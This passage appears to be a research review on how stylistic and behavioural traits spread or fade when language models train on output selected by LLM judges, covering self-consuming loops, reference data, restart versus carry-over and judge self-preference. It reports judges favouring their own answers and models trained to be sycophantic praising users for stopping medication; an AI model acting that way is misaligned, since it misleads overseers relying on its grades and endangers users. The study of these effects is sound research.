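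A weak preference leads to the same end point as a strong one, but more slowly. Suppose the judge scores lists only 0.1 higher than paragraphs, so that each round multiplies the odds of a list by about 1.1. If lists start in 20 per cent of answers, they would take 14 rounds to reach half and 36 to reach 90 per cent. Over a handful of public releases, with one round each, the change would be small. But a single release can involve many rounds of grading, so the number of releases alone is a poor guide to how much selection has taken place.

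If lists and paragraphs score exactly the same, their shares never change, but if one scores even slightly higher, eventually every answer takes that form. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to raters who disagree with one another and are sometimes inconsistent. When a model trains only on answers selected by such raters, small changes in the scores can again lead to a very different final model. Answers still concentrate when raters disagree, because selection then favours whatever scores best on average.

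#### Planes and confident guesses

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with a model that generated small photographs in ten classes, including planes, cats and ships. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, an image classifier scored them, and the researchers used the scores to choose 2,500 for retraining. When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, planes dominated the output within ten rounds.

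A second test, which is closer to stylistic bias, scored each image by the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever that guess was. The score was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of images became steadily more uneven. A judge told to reward clear answers could similarly make lists more common if it recognises clarity slightly more easily in lists. The experiment shows this mechanism in a real generator, but it used images and a fixed classifier, so it does not estimate how fast a style would spread in text.

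### Mixing in reference data

The concentration depends on training with selected answers alone. Ferbach and colleagues also studied a loop that adds fresh samples from a fixed reference source in every round, such as human writing or the output of the original model. In the terms used here, these samples are an anchor. If λ is the ratio of selected answers to reference samples, the update becomes

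p(t+1)(x) = [p(ref)(x) + λ × p(t)(x) × multiplier] ÷ (1 + λ).

Because the multiplier never exceeds *K*, they could prove that no answer becomes more than 1 ÷ (1 − λ(K − 1)) times as common as in the reference data, as long as λ is below 1 ÷ (K − 1). The same condition limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. The average score still ends up higher than in the reference data, so the anchor limits the judge's influence without removing it.

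With four candidates per prompt, the guarantee requires reference data to make up more than 75 per cent of the training set. If it makes up five sixths, λ is 0.2 and the limit is a factor of 2.5, so if lists appear in 20 per cent of the reference data, they can never appear in more than 50 per cent of the model's answers. The true ceiling is much lower, because even a judge that picked a list whenever a candidate contained one would raise the share only to about 29 per cent.

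Zhao and colleagues arrive at the same threshold, a reference share above 1 − 1/K. They also prove that, above it, the loop approaches a single resting point wherever it starts, and small changes in the scores no longer have large effects. Less reference data may be enough in practice. In the photograph experiment, the ten classes stayed roughly equal when two thirds of the training data was real, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

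### When selection first helps and then misleads

Developers use judges because selection improves models, so a theory of bias has to account for that improvement too. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, account for both in a loop where a verifier only accepts or rejects. They analyse a simple statistical model that predicts a number from several inputs. In each round the model generates data, the verifier discards points too far from its own estimate, which they call its "knowledge center", and the next model learns from the rest.

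At first, filtering helps even if that estimate is slightly wrong. A model that has learned from little real data makes large random errors, and rejecting implausible points reduces the total error by more than the verifier's bias adds. In later rounds there is less random error to remove, but the verifier's bias still affects the model. Yi and colleagues prove that the gap between the model and the knowledge centre shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

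The outcome therefore depends on how biased the verifier is. An unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth. With a mildly biased verifier, the model improves at first, then levels off or gets worse. With a strongly biased one, the model ends up worse than it began. Mild bias is the most troublesome for developers, because the early gains would give them a reason to continue.

In a simulation with a deliberately biased verifier, the estimates converged over 60 rounds on the verifier's centre rather than the true values. Other experiments support the early gains. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, a generator of handwritten digits that started with 500 real images nearly matched the quality of one trained on 60,000. A small language model that wrote news summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Its filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment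 did not test a judge with its own taste.

Ferbach and colleagues predict that only the highest-scoring answers will remain, while Yi and colleagues predict that the model will settle at a particular point. These results are compatible for style. If a judge's score peaks at answers of 200 words, the model should settle near 200 words. If the score rises with every added word, answers should keep getting longer until something other than the judge's taste stops them. Maximising the judge's taste therefore means producing the style it scores highest, which need not be an extreme.

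### More than one selector

Commercial models usually answer to several selectors. A developer's judge may filter the training data, and users may then decide which outputs spread and return in later data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, modelled this as two successive selectors, the Owner and the Public, each with its own scores. They found three long-run outcomes:

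- If the Owner and the Public have the same favourites, only those survive. Agreement speeds up the loss of variety.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives, and anything that just one of them likes best disappears.
- If their favourites do not overlap at all, the Owner determines the range of answers and the Public's preferences decide between the answers within it.

The researchers also prove that when the favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep what each side alone likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point. They tried the model on GPT-2, an early language model, with preferences about sentence length. When the two preferred ranges did not overlap, the average length settled at about four words, below the five or six that the Public preferred.

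The Owner's advantage in the third case depends on the assumption that each new model matches the Owner's picks exactly. If both sets of picks shaped every round equally, their multipliers would combine, and in the large-*K* case the output with the highest sum of the two scores would survive. Neither side would win just by going first. A developer who adds human ratings to a judge's scores may be closer to this arrangement.

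*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) covers a related case in which one group makes some of the picks and a second group makes the rest. The average score by the first group's standards keeps rising if the two groups' scores tend to rise and fall together. If the scores tend to move in opposite directions, the first group's average may fall, and adding real data does not reliably prevent this. A language model judge and human raters would normally agree that correct advice beats incorrect advice, so their overall scores should move together. A style that only the judge likes could therefore spread while overall human ratings continue to improve.

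The result that more selection always brings a model closer to the selector's taste holds for one model training on its own output. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when two models train on each other's output, selecting more data by human preference for one of them can weaken its match with that preference or even reverse the gain.

### When the judge's taste changes too

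Ferbach et al., Yi et al. and Falahati et al. all keep the judge's preferences fixed. When each new model becomes the next judge, those preferences may change. Falahati et al. leave this case to future work.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes move slightly towards the average of the generator's output in each round. If training uses only selected output, any single type of output can become the permanent winner, and a type with a large enough head start in both the model and the users' tastes will. With enough reference data, the process again settles at the same point wherever it starts.

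They tested this on the same ten classes of photographs. When the simulated users initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate when users preferred cats. With 90 per cent reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. However, the simulated users' tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the output in each round of the main experiment, so most of the effect must have come from the strong preferences the researchers set at the beginning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about selection than about changing tastes.

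*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, when models grade their own answers, the influence of a poor starting model fades quickly over the rounds. This seems to point the other way, but it is less reassuring about style than about flaws in the first model, because the signal generated during training replaces that influence, and a judge's stylistic taste would be part of the signal.

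#### A simple model of restart and carry-over

The following model is an illustration devised for this report, and its numbers are invented. It describes how common a style is by its log-odds, *s*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of answers that use the style to answers that do not. An *s* of 0 means that half of all answers use the style, and an *s* of 1 means that 73 per cent do. Log-odds are convenient because the large-*K* update adds a constant to them in each round.

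Suppose training under a judge adds *a* + *k*·*s* to the new model's log-odds of using the style, where *s* is the judge's own log-odds. The constant *a* is a taste for the style that every judge shares, however it writes. The constant *k* measures how much a judge's reward for the style increases with its own use of it, which is a form of self-preference.

Under restart, the judge's push is added to the original model's log-odds:

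s(t+1) = s(0) + a + k·s(t).

If *k* lies between 0 and 1, each generation multiplies the remaining distance to a limit by *k*. Setting s(t+1) equal to s(t) gives that limit as (s(0) + a) ÷ (1 − k). Under carry-over, the push is added to the predecessor's log-odds instead:

s(t+1) = s(t) + a + k·s(t) = (1 + k)·s(t) + a.

With s(0) = 0 and positive *a* and *k*, this grows without limit. For a = 0.4 and k = 0.5, restart gives log-odds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 in the first three generations and approaches 0.8. Carry-over gives 0.4, 1.0, 1.9 and 3.25 in the first four. The table shows these as shares of answers and adds the case in which judges have no self-preference.

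| Share of answers with the style | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, k = 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Restart, k = 0.5 | 60% | 65% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Carry-over, k = 0 | 60% | 69% | 77% | 83% | towards 100% |
| Carry-over, k = 0.5 | 60% | 73% | 87% | 96% | towards 100% |

Self-preference is neither necessary nor sufficient for runaway growth. Under carry-over, a judge with a fixed taste is enough to cause it, as in Ferbach and colleagues' results. Under restart, self-preference of 0.5 adds only 9 percentage points in the long run, and would have to reach 1 for the models to drift without limit.

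Self-preference can also work against a style that judges like. With the same numbers under carry-over, the judges' shared taste for the style and their self-preference cancel when 31 per cent of answers use it (log-odds of −0.8). A style that starts below that share becomes rarer in every generation, because the judges mostly write in another style and their preference for their own writing outweighs their shared taste.

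The model assumes that *a* and *k* never change, and it has no anchor to pull the style back. It also assumes that restarted models receive only scores. If the predecessor also wrote the training answers, its style would pass to the restarted model through them, and a restart would offer less protection.

#### What experiments would have to measure

Researchers would need to measure the share of answers with the style in every generation, including the starting model, on the same prompts to tell these histories apart. The four rows of the table are identical in the first generation. In the second, restart and carry-over with k = 0.5 differ by 8 percentage points, which a small experiment could miss.

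They would also need separate estimates of *a* and *k*. They could get these by building two judges that differ only in how often they use the style, and training copies of the same model under each. Suppose the judges use lists in 50 and 73 per cent of their answers, and the models trained under them go from 50 per cent to 60 and 71 per cent respectively. The models' final log-odds are then about 0.4 and 0.9, so *a* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.5. Repeating the test in later generations would show whether *a* and *k* stay constant.

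A test of the judge alone cannot supply these numbers. It might show that a judge prefers lists in 60 per cent of otherwise equal pairs, but the effect on the next model also depends on the number of candidates per prompt, the number of training rounds and the strength of the penalty for moving away from a chosen model. Measurements of self-preference therefore give the likely direction of *k* but not its size. Experiments that compare restart with carry-over would have to hold all of those settings constant, along with the share of reference data and the model used for the penalty.

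## The argument that inherited traits persist or fade

A third position is that a trait usually passes from one model to the next at about the same strength or weaker, and grows only under particular kinds of training. The best evidence for this comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

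### Seven exaggerated traits

Roe and colleagues gave each starting model a trait strong enough to track. "Bliss" is a mystical, effusive tone, and "lucky" is superstitious optimism. The other traits are sycophancy (flattering the user), hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment (here, recklessly risky advice) and pessimism about shares in the chip company Nvidia. Bliss, lucky and sycophancy are the closest to stylistic bias because they are partly matters of tone.

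The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This seed model wrote the training material for the next model, which wrote the material for the one after that. For each trait, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored answers to 12 questions for trait strength and for coherence, each from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

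That margin stops random variation in the scores from counting as growth, but it can also hide slow growth. A trait that gained two points per cycle would take eight cycles to count as growing, and a trait that started at 90 could never meet the margin.

The experiments covered three kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.
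- Fine-tuning on free-form documents, which imitates the way model-written web pages enter pre-training data. This used four Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.
- DPO, with Qwen3-4B.

For chat answers and documents, each cycle normally restarted from the original model. For DPO, the main version carried the weights over.

### Copying a predecessor's text

When models trained on their predecessors' chat answers, traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. With a few dozen, the results were erratic. The lucky trait grew when the seed set contained 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When models trained on documents, a trait grew in 12 of 270 runs.

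Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the chat runs that had amplified, using new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again. Hopelessness amplified in 36 of its 60 repeats, and the other traits together in 7 of 110. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 repeats amplified. This result is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems. For hopelessness and sycophancy, two extra examples could determine whether a seed model had the trait, so many retrained models lacked a trait to amplify.

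The argument from transmission chains also predicts that these traits will fade. The original models scored only about 2 to 5 out of 100 for hopelessness, so a chain drifting towards their prior should lose the trait, but more slowly when each cycle provides more examples. The results broadly fit both predictions. They give less reason to expect fading in a habit that models already favour, such as using headings.

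### Preferring the newest model's answers

In the DPO runs, every training pair contained a preferred answer from the latest model and a rejected answer from the original model. With carry-over, the bliss and lucky traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model one cycle older than the model that produced the preferred answers.

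With restarts, the growth mostly disappeared. The exception was training with a constant learning rate, which keeps the training steps large throughout, and a large set of pairs per cycle. Even then, scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

| Training material | Restart | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Traits mostly persist or fade, with isolated growth | Similar mixed results for hopelessness |
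| Documents | 12 of 270 runs amplify | No clear amplification |
| DPO pairs | Little or no growth | Growth in most settings, strongest for bliss and lucky |

Carry-over alone is therefore not enough to make a trait grow. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports that fine-tuning on chat answers with carry-over did not reproduce the DPO result, probably because copying has a fixed target. A model that already writes like its predecessor has little left to learn from the predecessor's answers. DPO instead rewards a model for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which it can keep doing after it has matched its predecessor.

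Roe and colleagues compared restart with carry-over, but they tied DPO's penalty on drift to whichever model the cycle started from. A restart therefore reset the penalty as well as the weights, and either change could have stopped the growth. The researchers' summary calls restarting "likely unrealistic" as a defence, since developers would lose their cumulative improvements. If resetting the penalty was the main reason the growth stopped, developers could keep the weights and tie only the penalty to an early model, but the study did not try this combination.

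The DPO runs also had no judge with its own preferences. The newest model's answer won every comparison, whatever it contained. A judge that always preferred its own answers to an older model's would produce the same pairs, so the set-up resembles an extreme case of self-preference. An actual judge might slow the growth by favouring the original model's answers once the newer ones became too effusive, or it might like effusiveness and speed the growth up. The chat and document runs involved no grading, so they provide good evidence about what passes through text but little evidence about selection by a judge.

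Commercial training also differs in scale and content from the experiments by Roe and colleagues, which used small datasets with extreme examples of each trait and no human text to dilute them. They chose these conditions because milder ones had produced no amplification, and reasoned that a trait that did not grow here was unlikely to grow in milder settings. That reasoning holds for copying, but a model that grades the next one would add a pressure that neither setting included.

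### What growth costs in coherence

Traits that grew usually made the models worse at writing. In one chat run, the lucky model scored almost the maximum for luckiness by answering mostly in strings of emojis. A misaligned model trained on documents produced short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on amplification, because a developer would notice such a model and not release it.

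DPO was a partial exception to this limit. Coherence scores usually stayed high while the trait grew, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle. In most of these runs, the models' choice of next words also became more varied, so they were not just repeating a few stock phrases. Sycophancy was another partial exception, with some models trained on chat answers remaining fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

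The limit is probably weaker still for ordinary stylistic bias. A model whose use of bulleted lists rises from 20 to 35 per cent is still coherent. Sentences got shorter in the DPO runs, which is also a change of style, and the coherence score largely failed to reflect it.

### Information from outside the chain

Theory offers another reason to expect limited drift, which is that most chains keep receiving information from outside. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that the things people talk about tell a learner nothing about which language to expect. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped that assumption. Let *x* stand for the objects or events that a learner sees, and Q(x) for how often the world supplies them. If learners think that some languages suit some worlds better than others, the chain settles at approximately

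Σ P(h | x) × Q(x),

where the sum runs over everything the world could supply. This is the average probability of a language given what learners see, before they hear anyone speak. It takes the place of the prior, P(h), and the approximation holds if each learner sees a representative sample of the world.

For a language model, the prompts correspond to the world. In the earlier example, learners had a prior of 0.7 for bulleted lists. Suppose that most prompts ask for opinions, and that learners consider such prompts four times as likely to go with paragraphs as with lists. The prompts alone then lower the probability of lists to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 4 × 0.3), or about 0.37, and the chain settles there instead of at 0.70.

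Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with chains of 20 people, who learned and passed on invented words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. When the sizes fell into two clear groups, the final words mainly distinguished large squares from small ones. When the shades did, the words mainly distinguished dark from light. The experiment had only two chains per condition, but the results consistently followed the structure of the squares. This supports the idea that outside information limits drift, but it does not show that inherited traits last, because the random words that began each chain did not survive.

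#### Keeping the old data

Original training data can provide the same kind of outside information if developers keep it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied model collapse, the loss of quality that occurs when models train repeatedly on model-written text. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories, starting each model from scratch. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next. The error stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the original ones and all earlier output.

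In a simple statistical model, whether errors keep growing depends on whether new data replaces old data or is added to it. If it replaces the old data, each generation adds a fresh random error of about the same size, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, any one model's output makes up a shrinking share of the training set. The squared errors then add up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a series that never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

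This result is about random errors, which partly cancel out, whereas a stylistic bias pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose that each model uses lists 2 percentage points more often than its training data does. If each dataset replaces the last, the tenth model is 20 points above the original data. If equal-sized datasets accumulate, the excess is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) points, which is about 6 points by the tenth model. The excess grows much more slowly this way, but the series has no upper limit.

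Fresh human data supplies one. In *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), a dataset gains *m* human examples and *k* model-written ones in each round. If training never adds more than δ to the bias already in the data, the total increase cannot exceed

((m + k) ÷ m) × δ.

If half the new data is human and half is model-written, a 2-point push in each generation can never produce more than a 4-point excess. If only a tenth of the new data is human, the limit rises to 20 points.

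δ depends on how a model generates text, because sampling preserves the proportions in the model's data, while always picking the most likely option overrepresents whatever is most common. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition grew more slowly when the models sampled than when they searched for the most probable text.

### Political bias in GPT-2

The conclusion of *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the case for persistence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of each article by continuing short passages from the original, and these versions became the training data for the next round. After the initial fine-tuning, a classifier labelled 53.7 per cent of the model's articles as right-leaning.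 The share rose to 67.6 per cent by the sixth round and then levelled off.

The writing deteriorated over the same rounds. By the tenth, one article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier gave it a 58 per cent probability of leaning right. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from how the classifier handles broken text.

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the deterioration. Keeping a random 10 per cent of the real articles in each round preserved the quality of the writing and left the right-leaning share at 41.9 per cent after ten rounds. Accumulating all the earlier data left it at 42.7 per cent. Both figures are below the starting share, so with balanced human articles, the measures that protected quality also kept the bias from growing.

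The evidence that bias can grow without a loss of quality comes from another version, in which the initial articles all came from centre outlets. The share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent over ten rounds, even though real articles in each round kept the quality up. However, those real articles also came from centre outlets, so they pushed the model towards the centre and closer to its human data. The bias still grew from one generation to the next, which shows that adding real articles can't be relied on to remove a bias they share.

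### How far the findings conflict

The GPT-2 result and Roe and colleagues' results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Roe and colleagues planted unusual traits in models that mostly lacked them, whereas GPT-2 already leaned right. Before any fine-tuning, 46.8 per cent of its articles were right-leaning and about 5 per cent left-leaning. If chains drift towards the prior, planted traits should fade and existing leanings should return or grow.

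GPT-2 also generated its text deterministically, which tends to exaggerate whatever is already most likely, while the models in the other study sampled their answers. The results are hard to compare because one study used a classifier to count right-leaning articles and the other scored the strength of a trait. If the 15-point rule applied to percentages, the main GPT-2 result would fail it with a rise of 13.9 points, and the centre-only result would pass with a rise of 15.3.

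The age of GPT-2 does not explain the difference. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar news task on Llama 3.1 8B in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. With carry-over, the right-leaning share rose from 55.9 to 71.4 per cent in three rounds. The researchers reduced the proportion of left-leaning prompts each round to imitate users leaving a service that suits them badly. This explains only part of the rise, because the share reached just 59.8 per cent when they kept the same prompt schedule but replaced the model's text with human articles. They also found that bias grew with restarts, although the shift in prompts had a less obvious effect there.

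Deterministic writing does not explain every case of growth either. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small Qwen model sample its text and compared restart with carry-over directly. The model repeatedly trained on biographies it had written, and the researchers measured how much its success at recognising people's professions differed between men and women. In one version, the model continued the openings of human biographies, so nearly half the text remained human. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. Higher figures in the table mean a larger gender gap, except in the last column, which gives the model's score on a general-knowledge test. The model scored 42.1 on that test before the loop began, and guessing would score about 25.

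| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Knowledge after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human openings, restart | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Human openings, carry-over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Whole biographies, restart | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Whole biographies, carry-over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

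Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarts partly reduce the growth of bias. On this measure, they did so only when the model continued human openings, and the difference after five rounds is smaller than some of the changes from one round to the next. When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap ended higher with restarts than without. With restarts and human openings, most of the increase came in the first round, which looks more like bias levelling off than compounding.

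Carry-over damaged general knowledge more consistently than it widened the gender gap. In the last row of the table, the gender gap rose for two rounds and then returned almost to its starting point, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. The model also became worse at identifying professions overall, so the narrower gap may reflect a loss of ability rather than fairer judgement.

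## Whether judges favour their own style or better answers

Judges often score their own answers highly, but this alone does not prove that they are biased towards them. The answers may be better than their rivals, or the judge may be lenient with all answers. A judge is biased towards its own answers only if it scores them higher than equally good ones by more than its general leniency explains.

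Leniency has little effect on training, because GRPO and DPO compare answers to the same prompt, and adding a point to every answer doesn't change the comparison. A judge's partiality to its own style is a greater concern for bias that grows over generations, because the answers the judge rewards depend on how it writes.

### Subtracting ability and leniency

When several models grade one another's answers as well as their own, simple averages can separate the three explanations. The scores below are invented.

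| | Answers by A | Answers by B | Answers by C | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Judge B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Judge C | 60 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Writer's average | 70 | 60 | 53 | 61 |

Model A gives itself the highest score in the table and C gives itself the lowest, so A looks like the vain one. But A is also the best writer and the most lenient judge. The self-preference residual is what remains after subtracting both:

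residual = score − writer's average − judge's average + overall average.

The last term adds back the overall level, which is subtracted twice because both averages contain it. The residual is 80 − 70 − 70 + 61 = 1 for A, 1 for B, and 49 − 53 − 53 + 61 = 4 for C. In fact, C added 9 points to its own answers and the other two added nothing. The residual is correctly largest for C, but it understates C's bias because those 9 points also raise C's averages as a writer and as a judge. With eleven models instead of three, C's residual would be about 7.4.

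In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied this calculation to eleven open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Every model graded every model's answers against a reference answer. The most lenient judge accepted 72 per cent of answers on average and the strictest 40 per cent, a wider gap than that between the models that wrote the best and worst answers. All eleven models favoured their own answers, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model favoured its own by 12.9 points, and the other ten by about 1.6 on average.

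### Comparing judges with an outside measure

Another approach is to compare a judge's verdicts with an independent estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other language models, called the gold judgment. The paper's bias score is the percentage of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the percentage that the gold judgment awards to it. In comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3 per cent and the gold judgment awarded it 54.5 per cent, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama awarded Qwen only 50.0 per cent, so comparing the two models' verdicts without the gold judgment would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

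The gold judgment matched human annotators on 74 of 100 test comparisons. Its main weakness for studying drift is that it comes from language models. If all models favour bulleted lists too much, the gold judges do too, and the bias score will not show this bias.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people instead. Trained annotators rated more than 5,000 answers by nine models, and the same nine models then rated them all. The researchers fitted a regression which, leaving out its constant terms, is

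judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias.

The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers by related models. In the paper's illustration, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25 scores its own answer 0.65 and another model's 0.40, although people rated both at 0.5.

The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive self-bias, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one. However, the human ratings were noisy, with chance-corrected agreement between annotators averaging only 0.28. If a model's answers were better than the human scores indicated, the self-bias term would include the difference, so some of the apparent bias in the stronger models may be accurate judgement.

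### When the judge's own answer is wrong

When a task has checkable answers, there is no need to estimate their quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. The analysis concentrated on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time.

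Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 such problems, only the model solves 96 and only its rival solves the other 4. The model could then choose its own answer correctly 96 times and incorrectly 3 or 4 times.

The 86 per cent need not reflect a judge's preference for its own writing. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may repeat it when grading, and would then accept the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. It counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge chose its own answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the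 individual results lost statistical significance.

The control also reverses an apparent effect of model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the bias score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion parameters. But a very weak model that judges at random picks its own answer half the time. If that answer is hardly ever the better one, the model's bias score will be over 40 points without any partiality. The table gives Roytburg and colleagues' figures for the same family of models on AlpacaEval, the set of general requests that both studies used.

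| Qwen2.5 parameters | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger models made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but about half of the 32-billion-parameter model's mistakes depended on whose answer it was. This is the more worrying result for whether bias compounds, since developers generally choose capable models as judges. The results also held when the replacement answers contained the same error as the judge's own, which suggests that this self-preference depends at least partly on how an answer is written or argued, and a successor could inherit that.

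### A taste that judges share

A judge may also favour its own answers because they are in a style that every judge likes. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two outside models had scored almost equally. They measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer regardless of the order, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat scored +31 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −23. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three did neither.

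Yang and colleagues say that the subtraction removes general preferences for a style, but it can't remove them fully. In the comparisons without the judge's own answer, either answer could be the one they tracked, so the baseline reflects how consistently a judge chooses, not which style it likes. If all 20 judges liked bulleted lists equally, models that write many lists would seem to favour themselves, and models that write plain paragraphs would seem to favour others. A shared taste would therefore produce roughly the mixture of positive and negative scores that they found. Its effects should largely cancel across the group, and the 20 scores average only +1.7 points.

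*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) separates the two effects more directly by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by one of the same five models, for products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, whereas people chose them 36 per cent of the time. After allowing for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general liking for model-written text, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero but is unlikely to be much above 5. The models' shared preference for model-written text was at least ten times as large.

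Żatuchin declares a commercial interest: owning a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. A similar analysis of another experiment gave 14.8 points, but each model's text in that experiment stated the model's own answer to a factual question, so preferring the text was the same as agreeing with the answer.

In the simple model of restart and carry-over, *a* represents the taste that judges share and *k* represents self-preference, so a style that all judges like could spread even if *k* were zero.

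### Two results that seem to conflict

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found almost no favouritism in a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 450 transcripts, from 1 to 5, on how well a model had behaved under pressure. Claude scored Claude models 0.34 points above the rest, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini also scored them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. The judges used the scale differently, with average scores ranging from 3.43 to 4.15. After Petrova and Burden adjusted for this, Claude's remaining preference for its own family was 0.01 points.

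The difference in scale does not explain the gap between this result and that of the eleven-judge study. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so 0.01 is 0.25 per cent of the range, about a tenth of the 2.6 per cent that Sai Teja and colleagues found.

The strength of the judges may explain more. The eleven vision-language models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the weakest was by far the most partial. But Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family were more partial, so strength alone does not reliably protect against partiality.

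The tasks also differed. Answers about pictures were often only a few words long, which left little room for style, so those residuals may mostly reflect judges overlooking their own errors. Petrova and Burden's judges applied written criteria to each transcript, which could have limited the influence of taste. However, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that removing such criteria did not weaken self-preference in medical evaluation. Every judge in that study ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even after adjustments for order and each judge's overall generosity.

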